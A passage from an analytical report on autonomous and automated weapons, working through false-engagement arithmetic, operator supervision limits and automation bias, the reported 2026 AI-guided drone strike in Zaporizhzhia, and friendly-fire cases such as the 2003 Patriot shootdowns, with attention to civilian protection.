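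The weapon also has to determine its own position. If its estimate of a target's position has a standard deviation of 30 m, a target that appears to be on the boundary is outside it about half the time. Barring the weapon from firing at targets that appear to be within 60 m (two standard deviations) of the boundary reduces that chance to about 2 percent at the edge of the remaining area. If the permitted area is a square 1 km on each side, this margin removes 23 percent of it. The margin does not help if somebody feeds the weapon false satellite coordinates, because that moves the whole boundary.

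The length of the time window should depend on how quickly somebody could arrive. If the nearest homes are 1.5 km away, a person walking at 1.5 m/s needs about 17 minutes to reach the area, but a car at 15 m/s needs only 100 seconds. A munition that takes three minutes to arrive could find a car that was not in the last reconnaissance picture. The window should therefore start when somebody last checked the area, which may be well before launch.

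### Narrower targets and exclusion zones

In the worked example with 20 enemy, 80 friendly and 900 civilian objects, the weapon made 9 of its 10.6 false engagements against civilian objects. Suppose the designers add a condition to the target profile, such as a visible gun turret, and that 80 percent of the military objects the weapon would have attacked meet it, but only 10 percent of the civilian ones do.

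| Class | Attacks before | Attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 19 | 15.2 |
| Friendly | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Civilian | 9 | 0.9 |
| **Share of attacks that are false** | **36%** | **13%** |

The weapon misses almost four more enemies, but attacks on civilian objects fall by 90%. Attacks on friendly forces hardly change, because friendly tanks also have turrets. These attacks now make up more than half of the false engagements.

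An exclusion zone around a friendly unit has to cover the warhead's danger radius, the error in the unit's reported position and the distance the unit could have moved since it reported. If the danger radius is 50 m, the position error is 20 m and the report is two minutes old, a soldier walking at 1.5 m/s needs a zone 250 m in radius, and a truck driving at 10 m/s needs one 1,270 m in radius.

A no-fire zone around friendly troops does the most harm when those troops are under close attack. If enemy soldiers are attacking a trench from 100 m away, they are inside the zone, so the weapon cannot fire at them. A commander may be right to shrink the zone so that the weapon can help, but this raises the risk of friendly fire.

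### The drone attack in Zaporizhzhia

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian-held city about 14 km from the front. It failed to get around a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) says the building was an apartment block and that people were sheltering beside it. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) relays the regional administration's statement from that evening, which reported two deaths so far and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy.

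The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. Channel 24's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ* gives its payload as up to 5 kg of explosive and its range as 30 to 60 km.

Most of what is publicly known about the drone's guidance comes from a New York Times investigation published that August, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises in detail. Ukrainian officials and experts believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, the onboard software was to choose the final target from the types of object it had learned to recognise. On this flight, the target was probably the propane tanks.

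The evidence for this comes from the fatal drone and from others that struck the city:

- The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside, which cost a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed hardware was its own.
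- The data on the computer was not encrypted. Ukrainian experts found terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said listed the objects it should recognise and attack.

The missing antennas prove little by themselves. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a preprogrammed route. The terrain images also fit that explanation, so the code is the most important evidence. DroneXL calls it proof of what the hardware was doing, which goes too far. The code can show what the software was able to attack, but only a record of its detections on that flight could show that it had selected the propane tanks before the drone hit the wall. The published accounts mention no such record.

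The physical evidence is also incomplete. The Times' reporters photographed the computers in two unexploded drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. DroneXL says that this wreckage also contained a Jetson Orin, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) mentions the computers only in other drones. All these accounts rely on the same investigation, so their agreement on other points does not independently confirm its findings.

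A report from before the attack offers some support. In the first days of July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Russian Molniya drone with no control antenna had struck a Ukrainian facility. He said it carried only a camera and a computer, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Beskrestnov is on the Ukrainian side, but his report cannot have been a reaction to the deaths on 6 July.

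Probably nobody was steering the drone that killed three Ukrainians, and there is fairly strong evidence that Russia was testing automatic target selection. It is much less certain whether the software had already selected a target on this flight. Headlines such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) present the autonomy as settled. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS was more careful. According to Rzeczpospolita, she said that if the findings hold up, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting AI.

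Whether the drone was autonomous is also debatable. Under the Pentagon's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group of targets, and the tanks resemble such a group if the operators meant only those at this station. If the software would have attacked any propane tank it came across, the drone was autonomous. It fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon more easily, because the operators set a general type of object and left the sensor to find the particular one.

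On either view the drone had a small area to search and a narrow target profile, but neither limit protected the people nearby. Its operators had chosen a petrol station in a city. Regina Kharchenko, the acting mayor, told CNN that such sites have "no military significance". *Now Russia and Ukraine are fighting it out on the gas station* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives her count of 54 strikes on the city's petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July, which killed four people and injured 29. A petrol station can become a military objective if it supplies an army, but the scale of the strikes suggests that Russia was attacking the stations whether or not each one supplied the army.

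The false engagement began when people chose the destination and the type of target. Nothing in the reports suggests that the software mistook the three victims for a target. The immediate failure was in navigation, and better collision avoidance might have kept the drone from hitting the wall. But even if the drone had flown around the building and recognised the propane tanks, it would have exploded next to stored fuel in the same neighbourhood.

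### Tests in Sweden and Crimea

Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano to independently pick* describes a Swedish demonstration earlier in 2026 of a low-cost loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors, running software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive, completing the mission in under 320 seconds.

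People had set the drone's limits beforehand. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person, and Tom's Hardware refers to parameters set by people. A pilot stood by to take over, but would need a radio link to do so. The mission itself did not need a link, which Scaleout presents as an advantage against jamming. Jamming would therefore prevent the pilot from intervening while the drone could continue its mission.

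Ranking targets creates a different risk. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says the onboard software selects targets according to the needs of the mission. Something always ranks first, even if the area contains only a tractor, a bus and a delivery van, so the weapon also needs a firing threshold. Tom's Hardware does not mention one, or any friendly or civilian vehicles that the drone had to leave alone. The demonstration is good evidence that a small drone can search, choose and strike within set limits, but one successful mission provides almost no information about its false engagement rate.

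Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that in recent months Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system, which selects its own targets, in combat in Russian-occupied Crimea. *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, reports him as saying that the drones had attacked fuel storage sites and military equipment and had killed no civilians.

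Fedorov had been in charge of the ministry that fights with such weapons, and observers cannot easily check his claim in occupied territory. He also did not say how many attacks there had been. Ten attacks without a civilian death would be compatible with a true rate of attacks that kill civilians as high as 26 percent, and 100 such attacks would be compatible with a rate of about 3 percent. Civilian deaths are also an incomplete measure of errors, because a drone may hit the wrong building when nobody is inside.

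The Crimea and Zaporizhzhia cases both involved fuel tanks. A camera may be able to recognise a tank, but the tank's shape does not show whether the fuel is for an army or for commuters. If Ukrainian planners confined their drones to military depots, they relied largely on that area limit to separate military targets from civilian ones, and its reliability depended on how well they had checked the depots.

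### Supervising several weapons at once

A person can veto an attack only if they have time to assess it. If a drone recognises a vehicle from 500 m and flies towards it at 25 m/s, the operator has 20 seconds before impact, and may need half of that to find the right screen and understand the picture.

The time runs out quickly when one operator supervises several drones. Suppose each drone proposes an attack every two minutes on average, at random times, and each proposal takes 10 seconds to check. If the operator is busy for a share u of the time and each check takes s seconds, a standard result from the theory of queues gives

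average wait = u × s / (2 × (1 − u))

| Drones per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait before checking starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1.7 seconds |
| 6 | 50% | 5 seconds |
| 9 | 75% | 15 seconds |
| 11 | 92% | 55 seconds |
| 12 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

With nine drones, waiting and checking take an average of 25 seconds per proposed attack, which is longer than the 20 seconds available. This happens even though the operator would appear to have a quarter of his time free. The delay is longer when proposals arrive together. If a group of six drones, like the one over Zaporizhzhia, proposed six attacks at once, the operator would take a minute to check them all.

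If an operator can only veto attacks, a late answer lets the weapon fire. An army can avoid this by requiring approval before each attack, so that a late answer means a missed target instead. It must also choose whether the weapon may fire when jamming cuts the radio link. Holding fire is safer but lets the enemy stop the weapon by jamming, while continuing to fire leaves it unsupervised when its operator knows least about what it is doing.

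Jamming in Ukraine pushes designers towards weapons that continue an attack after losing contact with the operator. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* quotes a spokeswoman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that develops military technology, on drones that need no link once the operator has locked on to a target. A person still chooses the target, but without a link cannot cancel the attack if a bus stops beside it. The same article cites Ukraine's Security Service on the drones used in Operation Spiderweb, an attack on Russian airbases. If they lost the signal, they were to follow a planned route under AI guidance and set off their warheads at the designated target. That may be reasonable at an airbase, where planners know the target and few civilians are likely to enter, but it would be hard to justify over a city.

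Recalling a weapon can save people if a ceasefire begins, a unit reports late or an officer realises that he entered the wrong coordinates, but it depends on the same radio link. Nobody can recall a drone that has no antenna, such as those over Zaporizhzhia. For such weapons, an expiry time that disarms the warhead is a partial substitute because it works without a link. It cannot stop an attack before the time is up, even if someone has already discovered a mistake.

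### Automation bias

An operator with enough time may still approve a bad attack because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Patriot crews relied heavily on their system's output in 2003.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who commented on the revision of Directive 3000.09, studied this tendency with Lauren Kahn in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Their experiment used a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion from a human or an AI adviser. The researchers varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less competent.

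People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. People's answers also depended on how difficult the task was, how much they trusted AI in general and how competent the adviser was said to be.

This result suggests that a short training course may make operators less careful than people who have never used the software, if it teaches them what the software can do but not how it goes wrong. The experiment is weaker evidence about how often a trained crew would miss an error, because the participants were members of the public, no missile was approaching and their mistakes could not kill anyone. After months of working with a system that is nearly always right, a crew could be more trusting than the participants were, or less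 trusting if they had seen it fail.

What an evaluator needs is the share of bad attacks that operators actually stop. In the worked example the weapon proposes 19 correct attacks and 10.6 false ones. Suppose the operator also cancels 10 percent of the correct attacks by mistake:

| Share of false attacks the operator stops | Correct attacks | False engagements | Share of attacks that are false |
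|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17.1 | 2.1 | 11% |
| 20% | 17.1 | 8.5 | 33% |

At 20 percent, the operator improves little on the 36 percent the weapon would achieve alone. Testers can measure this share by mixing false targets into an exercise without telling the operators which they are. The exercise should be long enough for operators to get bored, and errors should be as rare as in actual use. The operator should also have information that the software lacks, such as a second camera angle or a radio link to nearby units, because if both rely on the same blurred picture, they may make the same mistake.

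### Whether the limits protect friendly forces or civilians

A commander can order his own units to leave an area and confirm by radio that they have gone. But this would still leave the 9 expected attacks on civilian objects in the worked example, as perfect transponders would. The area can still be full of residents. Some will not have heard the warning to leave, and others may be too ill to travel or have nowhere to go.

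Evacuating residents reduces the expected number of attacks on civilian objects, but it can also make planners overconfident. Suppose an area contains 900 civilian objects and the weapon attacks 1 percent of them, or 9. If two-thirds of the objects leave, the expected number of attacks falls to 3. But if the planners then treat the area as nearly empty and lower the firing threshold, so that the weapon attacks 5 percent of civilian objects, it would attack 15 of the remaining 300, more than before the evacuation.

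Exclusion zones around units protect only friendly forces. Armies can draw similar zones around hospitals, schools and shelters, but those zones depend on old maps and do not follow people who move. A family that leaves a marked shelter for an unmarked cellar loses its protection. Narrow target profiles are usually better for civilians if they describe something civilians do not own. "Air-defence radar" fits that description far better than "propane tank" or "van".

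An operator's veto can protect both friendly troops and civilians, but the operator has more ways to check whether a target is friendly. He can call the unit that is supposed to be there, as American commanders did before the Reaper crew could fire on their own soldiers. For civilians, such as people in a passing car whom he has no way to call, he depends on the picture, the time available and his own caution.

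Armies also have a stronger interest in limits that protect their own soldiers than in those that protect civilians. A Russian drone over Zaporizhzhia was unlikely to hit Russian troops, so its operators could leave out the antenna, the veto and the means of recall at little risk to their own side. A low friendly-fire rate in such a place may only mean that no friendly forces were there. Before accepting an area as safe for an autonomous weapon, an evaluator should therefore ask for a separate estimate of how many civilians are there, including indoors, and when someone last checked.

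## Friendly fire by automated and human-operated weapons

Armed forces tend to investigate attacks on their own side more thoroughly than attacks on civilians, because they know who is missing and can question whoever fired. The best-documented cases with a highly automated weapon are from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. Both times the software reported an enemy missile that did not exist, and the people supervising it missed the error. In most of the friendly-fire cases since 2024, people decided to fire, and software played a smaller or unknown part.

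### How an investigator sorts the causes

An investigator reconstructs the engagement from recordings, logs and interviews, and asks for each step whether a correct result would have prevented the shot.

| Failure | Question | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensing** | Did the sensor report a real object in the right place? | Raw radar or camera recordings |
| **Identification** | Did the shooter have a working way to recognise a friend? | The transponder, the interrogator's log, the loaded codes |
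| **Software** | Given the sensor data, did the program reach the right conclusion? | The recording, replayed through the same software version |
| **Crew** | Would other trained people with the same screen and the same time have held fire? | Trials with crews who do not know the outcome |
| **Coordination** | Did somebody else have information that would have stopped the shot? | Radio logs, flight plans, orders |

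A program can fail because a bug makes it depart from its design, or because it follows a design that was unsuited to the war. Engineers who test the program only against its written design will find the bug but won't detect that the design is unsuitable.

The trials used for the question about the crew guard against hindsight bias. Once an investigator knows that the object was a friendly jet, the signs that it was a jet seem obvious and any signs of a missile seem less important.

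An accident can have several necessary causes. Suppose that 1 friendly aircraft in 100 has a silent transponder, that 1 in 200 flies a path that the software misclassifies as a missile's, and that the crew fails to catch half of the resulting false alarms. If these failures are independent, 1 friendly flight in 40,000 ends in a shootdown. An investigator could correctly blame the transponder, the software or the crew, because the aircraft would have survived if any one of them had performed correctly. Halving any of the three rates would halve the risk, so the best one to fix is the one that is easiest to halve, even if another seems more blameworthy.

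### The RAF Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and instantly killed the pilot and navigator. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

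The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. It also had permission to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated that one of these was coming directly towards them, and they had about one minute to decide what to do. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, received no reply, and fired.

The radar was correctly tracking a real object, and the software worked as designed, classifying missiles by flight path and other features, including a missing IFF reply. But its designers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might have missed a missile that nobody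 knew Iraq had.

The Tornado's transponder had passed a check on the ground, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The board ruled out the possibility that the navigator had switched the transponder off.

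The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF then in use, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them would have helped only if the aircraft's transponder could still answer in Mode 1, which it could not have done if the power failure had silenced it completely.

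The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is a minute away has a strong reason not to wait.

Coordination had failed in several ways. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriots were or which way they would fire. There were procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but an aircrew could use them only if they knew about the failure.

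*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and found no negligence. The RAF board also found that the crew had complied with the rules, but it concluded that the rules themselves were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. The board's account is more useful for prevention because some transponder will always be broken, and a weapon that destroys every aircraft with a broken transponder and an unlucky flight path is unsafe even if its crew obeys every rule.

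The RAF commander who reviewed the findings also proposed checking every aircraft's transponder by challenge and reply after take-off, and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led the later study of the crews' performance, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The software could then select a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

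On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from a bombing mission over Baghdad. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations for the US Navy, reconstructs what happened near Karbala:

1. An American E-3C radar plane tracked both jets and reported them as friendly.
2. Patriot tracked them too, but listed them as unknown, and nobody connected its tracks with the radar plane's.
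3. The software classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area the battery was defending.
4. The operator ordered the batteries to switch their launchers on, without examining the details of the track.
5. A few seconds later the system fired automatically.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes a Central Command summary in which people at two batteries and a command centre all took the jet for a missile and became "increasingly confident" as their reports matched. That confidence was justified only if the reports were independent. Suppose that a missile is 100 times as likely as a friendly jet to produce such a report, and that the odds before any report are 1 missile to 4,000 friendly flights. One report raises the odds to 1 to 40, or about a 2 percent chance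 of a missile. Two independent reports raise the chance to 71 percent. If both batteries run the same software and make the same mistake about the same object, the second report adds almost no information, and the chance stays near 2 percent.

Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that the ballistic missile was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker, there was no missile at that position, and it found the F/A-18 instead. CNA and Central Command say that the software misclassified the jet itself. Hawley had also described it that way ten years earlier, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007).

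A false track is a sensing failure, which engineers would address by looking for ways to filter out interference between radars, whereas a misclassified jet points to a problem in the software's rules for recognising missiles. The public evidence does not establish which occurred. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, had access to classified data but warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

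It is also hard to say who decided to fire. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers brought to ready, meaning only for the crews to prepare. He either did not know that the launchers were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. So the software chose the target and a person released the weapon without intending to. Commanders had introduced the standby rule to give people a second look, but it caused the order to prepare to act as an order to fire.

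Investigators disagreed about blame as well. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a finding that soldiers violated the procedures for readying the launchers, but this NBC News Clone article is a weak source because it is a reworked copy of a news story. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that nobody would face discipline.

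### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot crews engaged all nine, with eight clear successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same period, which the board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With 60 Patriot units deployed, the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

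American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war, and two of these were friendly jets. The same two errors give very different rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights that Patriot shot down | 2 of 41,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| American engagements that hit a friend | 2 of 11 | 18% |

A manufacturer could advertise the first figure while a critic quotes the second. For 99 percent of its attacks to be correct with so few missiles among so many flights, Patriot could have shot down no more than about 1 friendly aircraft in 450,000 flights. The 18 percent is also imprecise because it comes from only 11 engagements, and the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 percent.

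Mode 4 should have distinguished friendly aircraft from missiles, but the board found that it performed very poorly. Training exercises had already shown this weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The board also found that Patriot, the radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share and match their tracks as planners had assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

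Hawley learned from one of the manufacturer's engineers that they had adapted the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed warhead. Patriot works in lower airspace full of aircraft, so the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode.

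That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot needed the automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles quickly enough. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army was nevertheless confident in the system afterward, and in 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the consequences. Operational tests also showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. According to Hawley, the developers did not fully correct this, and training did not include information about it.

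Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that drilled routines and gave crews little practice in judgement.

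This history makes it hard to call either shootdown simply a human or a machine error. The software produced the wrong label, but the Army had known that it could, and had assigned crews who had little time to question the label and little reason to doubt it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if it is officially classified otherwise.

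### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, made the quickest change. After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred these units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Patriot units shot down no more friendly aircraft, but they did not launch again during the war, so this is not evidence that the weapon had become safer.

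Engineers later added a control called Weapon Safe. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, explains that the control blocks automatic launches until an operator explicitly consents to attack a particular track. It replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby. Readying a launcher no longer releases a missile by itself, which removes the hazard in the F/A-18 case, but an operator can still consent without checking.

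The Army also added checks by higher command before crews could fire, and included cases like those of 2003 in training. Instructors now teach crews that the system can be wrong and show them how to query its classifications. But by 2017 training was barely longer, and routine reassignments still moved operators out of their posts before they became experts. During tests of new Patriot software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

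The Defense Science Board asked for repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, better sharing of tracks and more control for operators. Mode 5 has since replaced Mode 4, although Patriot's use of it still had weaknesses in the 2013 test. In the letter *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley described the Army as slowly backing away from the fully automatic mode after 25 years of experience.

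With more human control, crews may approve too few shots in time when many missiles arrive together. Hawley would therefore keep the automatic mode, and argues for crews who know when to trust it. A sensible test for any such weapon is whether its crew can switch modes as the threat changes and can always tell which mode the weapon is in.

### A gun that fired at decoys and a gun that ran away

In one older case, the weapon did select its own target. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi anti-ship missile flew towards American and British ships off Kuwait. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, metal strips that decoy a missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, which was in automatic mode, targeted the chaff and fired. A few rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. A British destroyer shot down the missile.

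The gun's rules selected radar targets with suspicious movement, and the chaff met these criteria. The bullets hit the Missouri because it was in their path, and nothing suggests that the gun identified the battleship as an enemy. A check for friendly ships along the line of fire might have prevented the hits without any improvement in target recognition.

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla when it swung out of control and fired along a line of friendly guns. Early reports suggested a computer fault, while the military's inquiry later pointed to a mechanical one. On either account, the gun had not selected the soldiers as a target but had failed to stay pointed in a safe direction, although some writers list the accident among the mistakes of autonomous weapons. It is still a warning for such weapons,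 because even one with perfect target recognition needs a reliable way to cut off the firing circuit and physical stops that keep the barrel away from friendly troops.

### When pilots made the decision

Human-operated weapons caused more friendly losses than Patriot in the 2003 invasion. CNA attributes 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 percent, to friendly fire. It also describes two attacks by A-10 ground-attack aircraft in which the pilots could see their targets.

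On 23 March, at Nasiriyah, one company of Marines crossed a bridge and came under fire. A second company, unaware of this, called for air support, and the A-10 pilots were told that there were no friendly forces north of the bridge. The pilots attacked at least eight times. When the first company tried to retreat, the second told the pilots not to let them back across. According to CNA, American fire killed 10 or more Marines.

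Five days later, near Basra, two A-10 pilots attacked a column of British vehicles, killing one soldier and wounding four. The pilots had noticed something orange on the vehicles and thought it might be a panel marking friendly forces. They asked their controller, who told them that they were well clear of any friendly forces, and they decided that the orange objects were rockets.

The pilots near Basra saw the right evidence and asked about it, as careful operators should, but they discounted it after receiving a false answer. An autonomous weapon with the same error in its list of friendly positions would also have fired, unless its designers had programmed it to hold fire whenever a visible marking contradicted the list.

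In the third Patriot incident of that war, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he believed was an enemy missile system. Misidentification therefore endangered Patriot crews as well as friendly aircraft.

CNA draws on these cases, and on Afghanistan, to argue that having a human fire the weapon is not enough. Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan. In Kunar in May 2011, for example, soldiers expecting an attack mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, killing one and wounding four. Casualties fell after commanders did more of the work before operations, for instance by studying normal daily life, so that soldiers had fewer judgements to make in a hurry. Other things were also changing in Afghanistan, so this preparation may not have caused the fall, but the result is consistent with the Patriot cases,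 in which the important mistakes came long before the last minute.

### Recent cases

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, which was protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at a drone that turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper. Both missiles malfunctioned and fell into the sea without hitting the drone. German officials said that the crew had asked allies about the drone before firing and that nobody had claimed it. People decided to fire, and the main failure was in coordination, because somebody in the American forces knew whose drone it was.

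Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes Central Command's first statement that both aviators ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a crew under strain after the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group the crew was fighting, launched drones and anti-ship missiles earlier than expected. The ship also nearly hit a second jet.

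The Navy released its findings almost a year later, on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The War Zone reports many contributing problems, some systemic. The captain decided to fire, and the Navy's investigators judged that decision wrong given the information available to him. The case is sobering because a carrier group has nearly every advantage in recognising its own jets. It knows when they took off and when they should return, and they carry transponders and data links.

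In February 2026 the American military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas, near the Mexican border. Officials said the drone was seemingly threatening and inside military airspace, while members of Congress blamed poor coordination between the agencies. Sharing flight plans should be easier for two agencies of one government, working along the same border in peacetime, than for allies in a war. Military personnel used the laser, but it is unclear how much its software contributed to the identification.

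The loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, whose crews survived, has the least certain cause of these cases. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* contrasts two early explanations. Most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, but unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot the jets down. If those sources are right, a pilot made the decision, and the case is little evidence of a danger from AI. Iran does not fly the F-15, so recognising the aircraft type should have been enough for a person or a machine to hold fire.

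The opposite error is to hold fire on an enemy mistaken for a friend. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The first reports said that the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone due back at about the same time. Within days, officials said it might instead have flown too low for the base to detect, in which case nobody misidentified it. The mistaken-identity account remains unconfirmed, so Tower 22 is poor evidence that fear of friendly fire leads to deaths, although such errors surely happen.

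### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who or what decided to fire | Main failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **USS Jarrett, 1991** | Gun in automatic mode | Software, line of fire | Rounds hit a battleship; no deaths |
| **RAF Tornado, 2003** | Crew, relying on the software's label | Identification, software design, training, coordination | 2 dead |
| **Navy F/A-18, 2003** | Software, after an order not meant as an order to fire | Sensing or software, crew, coordination | 1 dead |
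| **Nasiriyah, 2003** | Pilots | Coordination | At least 10 dead, by CNA's count |
| **Basra, 2003** | Pilots | Coordination, identification | 1 dead |
| **Lohatla, 2007** | Nobody | Mechanical or software fault | 9 dead |
| **Frigate Hessen, 2024** | Crew | Coordination | Missiles missed |
| **USS Gettysburg, 2024** | Captain | Crew, coordination | Jet lost; crew survived |
| **Texas laser, 2026** | Military personnel | Coordination | Drone lost |
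| **Kuwait, 2026** | Reportedly a Kuwaiti pilot | Not established | 3 jets lost; crews survived |
| **Tower 22, 2024** | Nobody fired | Probably sensing | 3 dead |

Poor coordination is the most common failure in these cases, and better target recognition would not have prevented it. In at least five cases, someone on the shooter's side knew what the object was but the shooter did not. This is some reason to fund position sharing before better cameras. However, the pattern may be partly an effect of how cases come to light, because investigators can nearly always find someone who knew where a friendly aircraft was but could not do the same for a civilian car.

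The Jarrett case is the only one in which software chose the target and fired without a human decision about that target, though the F/A-18 case came close. The list is therefore mostly evidence about people using automated systems, and it offers little evidence about software that learns from examples. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) stresses that Patriot and Aegis follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why an input produced an output. The RAF board was able to name the criteria the Tornado had met and ask for tighter ones. A neural network that mistook a jet for a missile might contain no such rule, and engineers would have to retrain and retest it. The lessons about crews, such as the danger of too much trust and too little time, carry over better because they concern people.

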